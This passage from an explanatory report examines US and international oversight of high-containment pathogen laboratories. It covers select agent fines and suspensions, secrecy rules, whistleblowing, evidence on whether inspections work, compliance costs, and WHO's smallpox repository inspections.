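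CDC's investigation then found problems well beyond the missing reports. HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*, an archive of penalties, includes allegations that the university's responsible official failed to get approval before researchers sprayed select agents into the air and failed to apply for a necessary change to the university's registration.

Texas A&M University agreed in 2008 to pay $1 million for select agent violations. American School & University's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab violations* reports that this was the largest penalty for such violations up to that time, and that none of the researchers had lasting ill effects. The maximum fine for an institution was then $500,000, but *Enforcement of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations*, a summary by the CDC's Division of Select Agents and Toxins, indicates that the limits apply to each violation, so a settlement covering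 several can be larger.

According to the inspector general's archive, every institution that settled had denied liability. Texas A&M was more candid in public, answering "Essentially, yes" when asked whether it acknowledged the breaches, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. Its president, Elsa Murano, said that the university had proposed the $1 million fine itself, so that other institutions would know what to expect if they let standards slip. Most earlier fines had been between about $12,000 and $50,000.

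Later settlements have been much smaller. In August 2017 a Utah laboratory agreed to pay $250,000 over an allegation that it had given access to select agents to someone who lacked FBI clearance and later turned out to be legally barred from such access (HHS OIG's *Utah Laboratory Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2017)). One day earlier, a Michigan laboratory had settled an almost identically worded allegation for $55,000 (HHS OIG's *Michigan Laboratory Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2017)). There may have been good reasons for the difference, such as how long the access lasted or which agents were involved, but neither notice gives any, so another laboratory could not use them to predict its own penalty.

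The more worrying part of the Texas A&M case is that CDC learned of the infection only because an outsider kept asking for documents, even though the researcher had been diagnosed and her university knew.

### The Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, 2019

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) is the military's main laboratory for defence against biological weapons and works with Ebola virus and other select agents at BSL-3 and BSL-4. It is on the same Maryland base as the NIH laboratory that closed in 2025, but the two are separate.

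In May 2018 a flood damaged the steam plant that USAMRIID used to sterilise its waste water. The institute switched to a chemical system, which required new procedures. When CDC inspected in June 2019, it found that staff were not following those procedures consistently and that the new system had mechanical faults and leaks. The Army said that the leaks had stayed inside the laboratory and that nothing dangerous had escaped.

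In July CDC ordered the institute to stop its select agent work. When the suspension became public in August, CDC would not give its reasons, citing national security. Most of the early explanation came from the institute's spokeswoman rather than from CDC.

Local journalists later obtained some of the inspection findings. According to the findings, someone had repeatedly leaned into a room without the required breathing protection while colleagues worked on an infected monkey, a worker had handled biohazardous waste without gloves, and someone had propped open a door while removing waste. Inspectors usually struggle to catch everyday conduct like this.

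CDC allowed USAMRIID to restart some work in November 2019 and lifted the remaining restrictions at the end of March 2020, about eight months after the suspension began. The suspension was a heavy sanction because the institute employed hundreds of people and had to halt research that the Army considered important. It also shows that a civilian regulator can close a major military laboratory. USAMRIID belongs to a different department from CDC, which gave CDC an advantage it lacks when it inspects its own laboratories.

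During the pandemic, Chinese officials pointed to the unexplained 2019 closure of the laboratory at Fort Detrick to suggest that the COVID-19 virus had come from there. There is no good evidence for that, but a fuller explanation in 2019 would have made the rumour easier to rebut.

### When breaking the rules is cheaper than paying the fine

A fine deters a laboratory that considers only money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is more than the laboratory saves by breaking the rule.

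Suppose a company can save $100,000 by skipping maintenance on its waste steriliser, and there is a 5% chance that the regulator will find out and fine it. At the current maximum of $870,549 for a single violation, the expected fine is about $43,500, so the company saves money on average by skipping the maintenance. The expected fine would exceed the savings only if the chance of a maximum fine were above about 11.5%.

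Penalties are usually well below the maximum. HHS OIG's *Florida Company Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2018) reports that a company paid $100,000 to settle an allegation that it had sent a toxin to an unregistered buyer. With a fine of that size, the company in the maintenance case would break even only if it were certain to be caught.

A laboratory that breaks the rules is less likely to be fined than to be caught, because many referrals lead to no fine. USA Today reported in 2015 that CDC had referred 79 laboratories to the inspector general since 2003, and that 19 of them, about one in four, had paid fines. The fines totalled more than $2.4 million, an average of roughly $126,000 per laboratory.

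Laboratories don't decide purely on this basis. The people who would skip the maintenance also have to work in the building, and most scientists care about safety for its own sake. A suspension can also cost far more than a fine. If closing the company's laboratory would cost $3 million, a 5% chance of closure is an expected loss of $150,000, which is more than the company saves by skipping the maintenance. The power to stop work is therefore probably a stronger deterrent than the power to fine, and it works on federal laboratories.

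Raising the maximum fine would help with breaches that an inspector can easily see. It could backfire with accidents, because a larger fine also gives a laboratory more reason to hide them. A laboratory that can hide an accident will report it only if the penalty for hiding it, weighted by the chance of being caught, is clearly worse than the consequences of reporting it.

### What federal law keeps secret

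The regulator's annual report gives national totals for inspections, accidents and sanctions but does not name laboratories. The U.S. Code explains much of this. When someone makes a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal agencies involved may not release:

- registration and transfer documents, or information from them that identifies a registered laboratory or what it holds;
- the national database of laboratories and their agents;
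- the security measures at a particular site;
- any report of a theft, loss or release;
- the parts of an inspection report that identify a laboratory or its agents, if the agency decides that releasing them would endanger public health or safety.

The law protects accident reports more strictly than inspection reports. An agency must withhold every notification of a release, even a needlestick that harmed nobody. It can withhold identifying details in an inspection report under this law only after finding a danger. The law does not stop agencies from publishing statistics, and it does not authorize them to withhold information from Congress. The National Select Agent Registry's *Freedom Of Information Act* reproduces a parallel rule for the Agriculture Department.

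The security argument for secrecy is serious. A thief could use information about which laboratories keep anthrax and which of those have a broken alarm. Congress passed the law in 2002, after someone killed five people by mailing anthrax spores.

But people who live near a laboratory, scientists considering a job there, and local doctors who may have to treat its staff cannot find out from the regulator whether it has a good safety record. Outside researchers cannot test whether university laboratories have more accidents than company ones, or whether a fine led to any improvement. They have to rely on the regulator's account, which is often based on what the laboratory itself reported.

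The security case is also weaker for laboratories that are already well known. USAMRIID's work is famous, and the Wisconsin researchers who studied bird flu in dairy cattle stated in their paper that the program had approved their laboratory. A thief learns little from hearing that such a laboratory failed to train its staff two years ago and has since corrected the problem. Publishing a site's past safety breaches after a delay, without its security arrangements or exact holdings, would give neighbours much of the information they need at little risk. This would probably require a change in the law, at least for accident reports.

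The inspector general already compromises by identifying a laboratory that settles by its state and type but not its name, as in HHS OIG's *Wisconsin Laboratory Agrees to Pay $30,000 for Allegedly Violating the Civil* (2022). This compromise is odd. A Wisconsin resident learns that a laboratory in the state allegedly gave someone unauthorized access, but not whether it is nearby, while someone who knows the field could probably guess the name from a description such as "Arizona research university", the label in HHS OIG's *Arizona Research University Agreed to Pay $165,000 for Allegedly Violating the* (2014).

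### What records requests have uncovered

The secrecy rule applies only to federal agencies. CDC could not have given Hammond a report of the *Brucella* infection, but he could get one from Texas A&M because Texas's public records law covered it as a state university. The same approach would not work with a private university or a company, which generally does not have to answer such requests.

Journalists have since used state and federal records requests. In 2015 a USA Today investigation of high-containment laboratories across the country described hundreds of accidents, safety violations and near misses. In 2016, after the newspaper appealed a refusal, CDC disclosed that the select agent regulator had once suspended one of CDC's own laboratories and had referred CDC laboratories for possible enforcement six times. The regulator deserves credit for acting against its own agency, but for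 years nobody outside could have known that it had.

ProPublica reported in 2020, based on university documents, that the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill had told NIH about 28 incidents involving genetically engineered organisms since 2015. Six involved coronaviruses created in the laboratory, and in one of these a mouse bit a scientist through the gloves. The university had removed details from the documents, including some that would have helped outsiders judge how dangerous the viruses were.

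In 2022 The Intercept described more than 5,500 pages of NIH accident reports. One concerned a graduate student at Washington University in St Louis who pricked her finger in 2016 while working with chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain. She told her supervisor only after she fell ill. An inspection would probably not have revealed the needlestick, and it might never have been reported if she had stayed well.

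These investigations don't show how often accidents happen, because the journalists wrote about the laboratories whose records they could get, and laboratories that report honestly produce the most records. The documents do show that the government could release useful safety information without helping a thief, since some agencies and universities have already released it. But getting it can take a determined reporter years. ProPublica's *42 USC 262a(h)(1)(C)*, a tally that seems to cover 2008 and 2009, counted 25 times that HHS and the Defense Department used the secrecy rule on site security.

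### Public minutes and unpublished risk reviews

According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), an NIH rule requires institutions to publish the minutes of their biosafety committee meetings without waiting for a request. The rule applies to institutions with NIH funding for work on spliced or synthetic genetic material, and it covers every meeting held on or after 1 June 2025. Institutions must post the minutes on a public website as soon as the committee has approved them. NIH has also begun to publish the membership of every active committee registered with it.

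Before the new rule, an institution had to provide its committee's minutes only when someone asked. The Sunshine Project tested this in 2004 by writing to several hundred committees, and many sent nothing or sent minutes with too little detail to be useful. Neighbours can now see, without asking, what the committee discussed before it approved a project. The minutes are less useful for checking what happened in the laboratory afterwards. The committee also writes them itself, so they can contain little about the risks if the committee barely discussed them.

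There seems to be no systematic count of how many institutions comply, and GAO did not attempt one. A researcher could make one without much difficulty by checking the website of each institution on NIH's list of committees for recent minutes. Missing minutes wouldn't always mean a violation, because a small institution's committee may not have met. The draft policy of August 2026 would add online reports of minor incidents, but unless NIH checked, it would be just as unclear whether a missing report meant a violation.

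The second development is the report itself, which GAO completed in January 2026 and released in February. GAO examined how HHS agencies assess the risks of pathogen research before they fund it or carry it out. It found that the agencies generally had suitable procedures, though it did not check whether the agencies followed them. It criticized the agencies for sharing important information with other parts of the government but not with the public.

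NIH told GAO that it had supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents covered by federal policy on dual use research. In December 2024, HHS agencies reported to the White House on the risks they had identified in such research and the precautions taken. But the public could read about only the few projects sent to a special review for the most dangerous work. Four projects had gone through this review since 2018. HHS found three acceptable after changes and did not fund the fourth.

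Officials at the Food and Drug Administration said they did not publish such information because they did not have to. Officials at CDC and at HHS's emergency preparedness agency supported releasing more, such as the number of projects their agencies had turned down because of risk. CDC officials added that the agencies should first consider security and proprietary information. Totals like these would not identify any laboratory, so the usual security objection hardly applies to them.

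GAO recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the number of higher-risk projects it supports. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, but said that dangerous gain-of-function research was suspended until the government had a new policy, and that it would then ensure transparency about the scope of the research and the precautions. The government issued that policy in July 2026, but agencies are still working out how to apply it. HHS's promise may also be narrower than the recommendation, which covers pathogen research in general.

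### Whistleblowers and confidential reporting

A laboratory's own staff are the people most likely to know about a hidden breach. But the confidential reporting systems of the two inspectors general have received at most five reports a year since 2015. They received one in 2024, when almost 9,000 people had clearance to work with select agents.

Staff may rarely see problems that their own institution won't fix, or they may not know about the reporting channels or trust them. A BSL-4 team can be so small that a complaint about one shift identifies the person who made it. The inspectors general also ask the Federal Select Agent Program to assess each report, so a CDC scientist's complaint about a CDC laboratory may go back to a program that CDC helps to run. The whistleblower at Rocky Mountain Laboratories got results by a different route, when the claims reached a newsletter and a senator.

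Federal law forbids retaliation against whistleblowers who work for the government, its contractors or its grant recipients. Staff at private laboratories without federal funding rely mainly on workplace safety law and any protections their state provides. Legal protection also does little to reassure a young scientist who needs a reference from the person they would be reporting.

Getting people to report their own mistakes is harder still. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. The FBI investigated, and he went to prison. The jury convicted him mostly over his research contracts, and also for improperly shipping bacteria to Tanzania, but not for losing the vials. Still, many scientists concluded that reporting missing vials to the authorities could end a career.

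Aviation has dealt with this problem by separating the people who collect reports from the people who punish. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports of their mistakes and near misses to a system run by NASA, the space agency. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, pays for the system but does not learn who wrote the reports. If it discovers a violation by other means, it will generally not fine a pilot or suspend their licence, provided that the violation was unintentional and the pilot reported it within 10 days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

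A federal task force recommended a similar voluntary system for laboratories in 2009. The strongest argument for it is that near misses are the most useful warnings and the easiest to conceal. If five laboratories report that the same brand of glove tears at the thumb, the rest can change gloves before anyone becomes infected. A regulator that hears only about exposures will learn of the problem after someone has been exposed.

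A reporting system like aviation's would have two problems in laboratories. There are so few BSL-4 laboratories that colleagues could recognise an unusual accident even without names, whereas one near miss is hard to trace among the around 100,000 reports NASA receives each year from a huge industry. A promise of leniency could also protect someone who is repeatedly careless, unless it had limits like those in aviation.

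Confidential reporting would also have to leave in place the existing duty to report thefts, losses and releases, since workers and neighbours may need treatment quickly and the FBI may need to look for a thief. It would be most useful for mistakes that duty doesn't cover, such as a torn outer glove or a skipped check that someone noticed in time. Laboratories currently have little reason to tell anyone outside about those mistakes.

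## Do inspections and record-keeping make laboratories safer?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study comparing accidents at high-containment laboratories that inspectors visited with accidents at similar laboratories that they visited less often or not at all. The case for inspection therefore depends on incomplete accident reports and on experiments in other workplaces, whose results may not apply to laboratories.

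One obstacle is that serious infections are rare. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, CDC received 639 reports of select agent releases in the United States from 2004 to 2010, and 11 of them involved an infection. Nobody died, and none of the infected people passed the disease on.

Suppose the regulator randomly split its registered institutions into two equal groups and inspected one group much more intensively. At the overall rate of 11 infections in seven years, the other group would have fewer than one infection a year. By the usual statistical standards, the trial would need about 60 years to have an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of infections. To detect a 9% reduction, roughly what researchers have found in ordinary workplaces, it would need more than 2,000 years.

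The trial could count releases instead. Registered institutions reported 83 in 2024, so if more frequent inspections halved that number, the trial might show it within two years. But institutions that are inspected more often may also report more of their accidents, which could make inspection look harmful.

A cheaper approach would be to score laboratories on their safety arrangements and see which ones later had accidents. *Assessment of biorisk management systems in high containment laboratories* already reports checklist scores from 2016 and 2017 for 25 BSL-3 and seven BSL-4 laboratories in Europe. The laboratories differed, with ventilation scores ranging from 0.58 to 1.00. Researchers would still have to follow them for years to learn whether those with low scores had more accidents.

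### What the accident reports show

The most cited recent count of laboratory-acquired infections is *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, by Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023). They searched journals, biosafety databases and online reports and found 309 infections with 51 pathogens. Eight people died, three from meningococcal disease and two from plague.

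Most of these infections happened outside high-containment laboratories. About 81% involved pathogens in risk group 2, while 39 infections involved risk group 3 and three involved risk group 4. *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, accounted for half of the total. One American outbreak accounted for 109 cases among students in teaching laboratories, staff in clinical laboratories, and some of the children they lived with.

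Blacksell and colleagues attributed 69% of the infections to procedural errors, such as poor technique, inadequate training or the wrong protective equipment. The *Salmonella* cases dominate this figure too. Without them, procedural errors account for about 41% of infections, and many of the other reports give no clear cause. The share matters because inspections are weakest at checking everyday conduct, so they would probably miss many of these errors.

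The review also found 16 escapes, 12 of which went beyond the laboratory's outer barrier. By far the worst was in 2019, when *Brucella* bacteria escaped from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, and led to 10,528 infections, 34 times as many as all the laboratory-acquired infections in the review. The reported cause was expired disinfectant, which an inspector can detect by checking the label. This is some reason to think that inspection could prevent a disaster, although it is easier to see what should have been checked after an accident than before it.

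Counts of laboratory-acquired infections depend heavily on how thoroughly people search for them. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. That is more than twice the earlier total, though the newer count covers only about three more years. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that every existing list of accidents is incomplete, partly because the underlying case reports rely on self-reporting.

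It is therefore hard to say whether laboratories have become safer. A 1951 survey of about 5,000 American laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Blacksell and colleagues say a crude comparison suggests that infections have become rarer since then, possibly because of better practice and greater awareness of the hazards. They also warn that the published cases could be only a small part of the total.

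### Why accident rates cannot be compared

Canada has some of the best national data because its law requires every licensed laboratory to report exposures to pathogens in risk group 2 or above. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed incidents in 2024, affecting 132 people. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96.6% of 1,058 affected people from 2016 to 2024 did not develop an infection, which leaves about 36 who did.

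*Laboratory Areas*, a guide from the International Society for Infectious Diseases (ISID), summarises older surveys of laboratory staff in the United States. The table shows their result alongside the Canadian rate and two rates calculated from the select agent figures.

| Laboratories and period | What is counted | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| US laboratories in surveys, 1978–1986 | Infections per 1,000 employees | 3 to 3.5 |
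| US select agent work, 2004–2010 | Infections per 1,000 people with clearance (2010 number) | About 0.15 |
| Canadian licensed laboratories, 2024 | Confirmed exposure incidents per 1,000 licences | 67.5 |
| US registered select agent entities, 2024 | Reported releases per 1,000 entities | About 360 |

The reported infection rate for select agent work is about 20 times lower than the rate in the old laboratory surveys, but the difference may not be due to regulation because the two rates aren't directly comparable. The surveys covered clinical laboratories and common infections, while the select agent rate covers only listed organisms. The select agent rate is also calculated per person with clearance, including people who may rarely handle a pathogen.

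The other two rates give the opposite result, since American select agent institutions seem to have five times as many accidents as Canadian licence holders. This comparison is no more reliable, because a release counted in the American figures does not necessarily expose anyone. The Federal Select Agent Program agreed that 42 of the 273 releases in 2024 carried minimal or no risk of exposure. One American institution may also contain dozens of laboratories, and the two countries regulate different organisms.

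Knowing how many hours people worked would help regulators compare laboratories, but they would also need to know what share of accidents people report. Suppose one laboratory reports four accidents in 100,000 hours of work and another reports two in 10,000 hours. The second laboratory's reported accident rate is five times as high. But if its staff report every accident while staff at the first report only one in ten, the first laboratory's true rate is twice that of the second. Regulators generally know neither the hours nor the share reported. Tran and colleagues say they do not even have the size of each Canadian laboratory's workforce.

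Inspections can distort the rates by prompting laboratories to report more. The Canadian rate for 2024 was above the 2016 to 2023 average of 55.5, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Tran and colleagues think more reporting may explain part of the rise, because the regulator had been using webinars, courses and inspections to remind laboratories of their duty to report.

The differences between types of laboratory are just as hard to interpret. Private companies averaged 11.5 incidents per 1,000 licences between 2016 and 2023, compared with 165.3 at public health laboratories. Companies may be safer or do less hazardous work. They may also report only the accidents that many colleagues witnessed, which could explain why each incident at a company in 2024 affected four people on average, the highest figure for any type of laboratory. Tran and colleagues suggest that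 more people may have been working nearby when those incidents happened.

There is even less evidence about record-keeping. Canadian laboratories attributed 38% of the confirmed incidents at least partly to problems with written procedures. That category combines missing procedures, wrong procedures and good procedures that staff didn't follow. Better paperwork would do little about staff not following good procedures.

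### Inspections in ordinary workplaces

The best evidence on inspection comes from California, where the state's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random. This matters because inspectors normally go where they expect trouble, which makes inspected workplaces look worse than others. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked.

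Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages or sales. The injury and cost figures imply that the average cost per claim fell by about a fifth. If inspected firms had discouraged staff from claiming, mostly for minor injuries, this average should have risen. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a few very expensive injuries can change the costs a lot.

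The same researchers later studied a federal programme. It targeted workplaces with two to four times the national injury rate, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the project's funder, Arnold Ventures. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a 9% reduction.

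Other results are weaker. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that triggered a federal inspection. Inspections reduced a broad group of injuries that included those leading only to lighter duties or a different job, but had no detectable effect on injuries that kept people off work. Tompa and colleagues (2016) reviewed earlier studies and found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they end in a penalty, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. If that is right, it matters for select agents, because the regulator refers at most seven institutions a year for a possible fine.

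The Californian result probably applies best to laboratories that nobody inspects now, such as those of a private company that grows tuberculosis bacteria outside the select agent rules. The study compared inspection with no inspection. A BSL-4 laboratory already has an inspection every year, and a second would probably add less than the first. The result is also more relevant to needlesticks and cuts from broken glass, which resemble ordinary workplace injuries, than to the escape of a virus.

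Fewer minor injuries do not guarantee fewer disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later found that BP had mistaken its falling injury rate for a sign that it was controlling its major hazards. Slips and cuts at a refinery have different causes from explosions. Similarly, a laboratory could reduce needlestick injuries while the drains that carry its contaminated waste deteriorated.

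### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether pollution auditors report truthfully. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team re-measured some of their readings without warning. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

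Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements put the share at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

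The trial changed how auditors were chosen, how they were paid and how their work was re-checked all at once, so it cannot show which change had the largest effect. False reports were also routine before the trial began. By contrast, American select agent inspectors are public employees whom the laboratory neither chooses nor pays, and there is no evidence that they falsify their findings.

The experiment is more relevant to the private contractors that many laboratories hire to test filters, airflow and safety cabinets. Another contractor can repeat those tests, just as the second team in Gujarat could return to the same chimney. A regulator could assign the contractors, pay them from a common fund and re-test a sample of their work at fairly low cost. This approach would not work for past events such as a torn glove or a skipped step, because nobody can go back and measure them.

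### Publishing violations

Inspection may also influence workplaces that no inspector visits. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about employers fined more than a threshold amount, usually $40,000. Employers fined slightly less had often behaved just as badly but received no publicity, which created a natural comparison.

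Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used that cutoff to study other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. After a press release, these neighbours had fewer injuries, and inspections of them found 73% fewer violations. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release. He found signs that employers worried mainly about how their own workers would react.

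A study of mining partly replicates this finding. A 2010 law required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public elsewhere. Christensen and colleagues (2017) found that injuries at those mines fell by 13% compared with other mines, while productivity fell by about 1%.

American select agent laboratories receive almost no publicity of this kind, because the regulator does not name the ones that break its rules. Naming them might partly work, since scientists care about their reputations and universities compete for staff and grants. But a high-containment laboratory may have no similar laboratory within five kilometres, so any effect on other laboratories would have to spread through professional networks. Fear of publicity might also lead laboratories to hide accidents. To reduce that risk, the regulator could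 publish its inspectors' findings, as OSHA did in its press releases, and keep reported accidents confidential.

### What the rules cost

The main study of how the select agent rules affected research is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, by Dias and colleagues (2010). They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola virus from before and after the rules became stricter, and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unregulated bacterium.

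Research continued under the rules. The number of papers rose after 2002, new scientists entered the field, and more institutions worked together. But authors left at a higher rate than in *Klebsiella* research, and each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in grant money as before.

That increase is an upper limit on the cost of compliance. Federal funding for biodefence grew enormously after the anthrax letters of 2001, and some of it paid for buildings, equipment and vaccine development, which produce few papers. A field that suddenly receives far more money will probably produce fewer papers per dollar under any rules. The study counted papers, not accidents, so it cannot show whether the extra spending made laboratories safer.

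The select agent program had 105 withdrawals between 2015 and 2024, or about 4% of registered institutions a year, and total registrations have generally fallen since 2015. The number of withdrawals alone doesn't show whether the rules drove these institutions out, a question critics of regulation could reasonably raise. An institution may also leave because a grant ended, a scientist retired or it had only been storing old samples.

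Even the reason institutions gave in 2024, that they no longer needed the organisms, is ambiguous. A laboratory might stop needing anthrax because it finished its project, or because its scientists switched to an unregulated organism to avoid the paperwork. The figure also leaves out scientists who never applied. A better test would be to ask departing institutions what they will work on next, and to check whether scientists return to an organism after the government takes it off the list.

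The program requires substantial paperwork. Of the 960 changes to registrations that it approved in 2024, 551 altered the aims of an existing project or the documents attached to it. Research often changes direction when an experiment fails, so the need for approval affects ordinary scientific work. *Oversight Without Obstruction* (Manuel, 2008) quotes a scientist who had worked at the government's animal disease laboratory on Plum Island, New York, as saying it had so many checks that "it's amazing we get any work done". He meant it partly as praise, because he was explaining why an infected insect was very unlikely to escape.

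The more serious complaint is that paperwork distracts from real hazards. In *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), a National Academies committee argued that regulators should not require laboratories to count vials of living organisms, because it thought such counts gave a false sense of security. The committee preferred controlling access to the stocks.

Some safety rules have little evidence behind them. In *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) worked with a group of specialists to review the evidence for nine pathogens or groups of pathogens. They found little evidence on how often laboratories should re-test their safety cabinets, though most do it every year. They also found disagreement about the order in which staff should take off protective equipment, and doubted that everyone required to shower before leaving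 needs to. They warn that unnecessary measures can overburden and distract staff, and that unsound ones can make staff feel safer than they are.

An inspector can verify that a laboratory follows such a rule, but nobody knows how much safer following it makes the laboratory. The complaint that paperwork leads to accidents is plausible, but none of this research measured whether staff with more paperwork have more accidents. The case for inspection also lacks a direct test.

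### Matching the checks to the risk

The usual reply to these complaints is that regulators should check the most dangerous work closely and leave the rest alone. Richard Besser, then a senior CDC official, took roughly this position in Manuel's article, saying new rules should be very likely to improve safety and should not restrict research unnecessarily. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* applies the same idea to containment. It bases precautions on how much exposure a procedure creates, so the same organism might need different containment in different experiments.

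Good evidence supports targeting inspections, though it doesn't come from laboratories. In another trial by the Gujarat researchers, published in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the regulator doubled its inspections of some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, because the random visits reached fewer of the worst polluters than visits the regulator chose itself. The researchers estimated that inspections targeted by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated that inspectors in the American federal programme could have prevented about twice as many injuries by visiting the workplaces where the most injuries were predicted.

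Laboratory regulators have less evidence about which sites are dangerous than the Gujarat regulator, which knew from experience which plants polluted heavily, or OSHA, which had thousands of injury records. They have few serious accidents to study, and the laboratories that report the most incidents may be the most honest rather than the least safe. The scores that the Federal Select Agent Program uses to schedule inspections are a sensible guide to how bad an accident could be and which laboratories struggle with the rules, but nobody has published a test of whether they predict accidents.

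The program could collect better evidence without inspecting any laboratory less often. It already announces some verification visits and not others. If it chose at random which visits to announce, it could learn within a few years whether advance notice changes what inspectors find. It could also choose a small share of its extra visits at random, which would show whether institutions with low risk scores have fewer problems than the rest.

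## Can anyone inspect a laboratory in another country?

A national inspector's powers end at the border. British inspectors can enter a laboratory in Surrey but not one in France, and no international body has a general right to enter either. RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025), a commentary by an infectious disease researcher, points out that governments do not have to tell any international body which BSL-4 laboratories they have.

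The World Health Organization (WHO) can ask a country for access to its laboratories but cannot require it. In July 2021 it proposed audits of laboratories in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors identified the first cases of COVID-19. China refused, and the audits did not happen. The pandemic agreement that WHO's members adopted in May 2025 barely changes this, since it mentions managing laboratory risks only twice. RAND's commentary proposes a legal duty to report laboratory accidents internationally and voluntary outside assessments every two years, but WHO's members would have to adopt both.

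### The two smallpox laboratories

WHO inspects the two laboratories allowed to keep the smallpox virus: CDC's in Atlanta and a Russian state laboratory called Vector, near Novosibirsk in Siberia. A 2007 resolution of the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, gives WHO this mandate. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, a team of independent experts must visit each site every two years, and WHO must publish the team's reports after removing sensitive scientific and security details.

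WHO (2018) reports on a five-day inspection of CDC in May 2017. The team spent one day inspecting the containment laboratory, its mechanical systems, the specimen store and the isolation hospital, though only two inspectors could enter the long-term store. The team also read records and questioned staff. Two people from the Russian laboratory observed, but had to leave when the inspectors conferred in private or gave CDC their results. The inspectors rated each problem on a three-step scale, from "improvement advisable" to "immediate correction required". CDC had 30 days after receiving the report to send WHO a plan for fixing the problems.

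Inspectors come during the annual maintenance shutdown, when staff have decontaminated the laboratory and visitors can enter areas that are hard to reach while people are handling live virus. Nobody is doing practical work then, so the 2017 team could not watch how staff behaved. It partly made up for this by choosing archived security footage of one transfer of material and comparing it with the written procedure. Few ordinary inspections seem to do this, though it is a sensible way to check conduct that an inspector would otherwise miss.

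The team found nothing in 2017 that needed immediate correction. Some training records lacked the trainer's signature, a problem carried over from the previous visit. The inspectors also asked for the protocol for testing fumigation in the isolation hospital and did not receive it, so they left that finding open. WHO can request improvements but has no power to close the laboratory. The two laboratories had agreed in advance to what the inspection would cover and to the rating scale.

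The latest visits were to Vector in November 2025 and to CDC from 27 April to 1 May 2026. WHO (2026) summarises the CDC visit much like the 2017 one: inspectors found sustained compliance with international standards and nothing that needed immediate correction, and they requested an action plan. The two-year schedule has often slipped. WHO lists no inspection of Vector between February 2019 and October 2023, although the pandemic probably explains much of that gap. Publication can also be slow. The report on CDC's May 2022 inspection, WHO (2024), has a reference number from 2024.

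Russia and the United States probably accept these visits because they want to keep the virus. Other countries have long pressed them to destroy it, and a good inspection report helps them argue that they store it safely. Most laboratories have no such reason to admit foreign inspectors. The inspections cover only the two declared stocks, so they could not have found the forgotten smallpox vials at NIH.

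### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce, acquire or stockpile biological weapons. It has 189 member states, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

The convention's central rule, which diplomats call the general purpose criterion, prohibits everything relevant to the treaty unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. For example, a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The convention has no list of banned organisms. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the rule's wording keeps the ban up to date because it covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. The wording also makes compliance depend on what people intend to do, which an inspector cannot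 determine by examining a vial.

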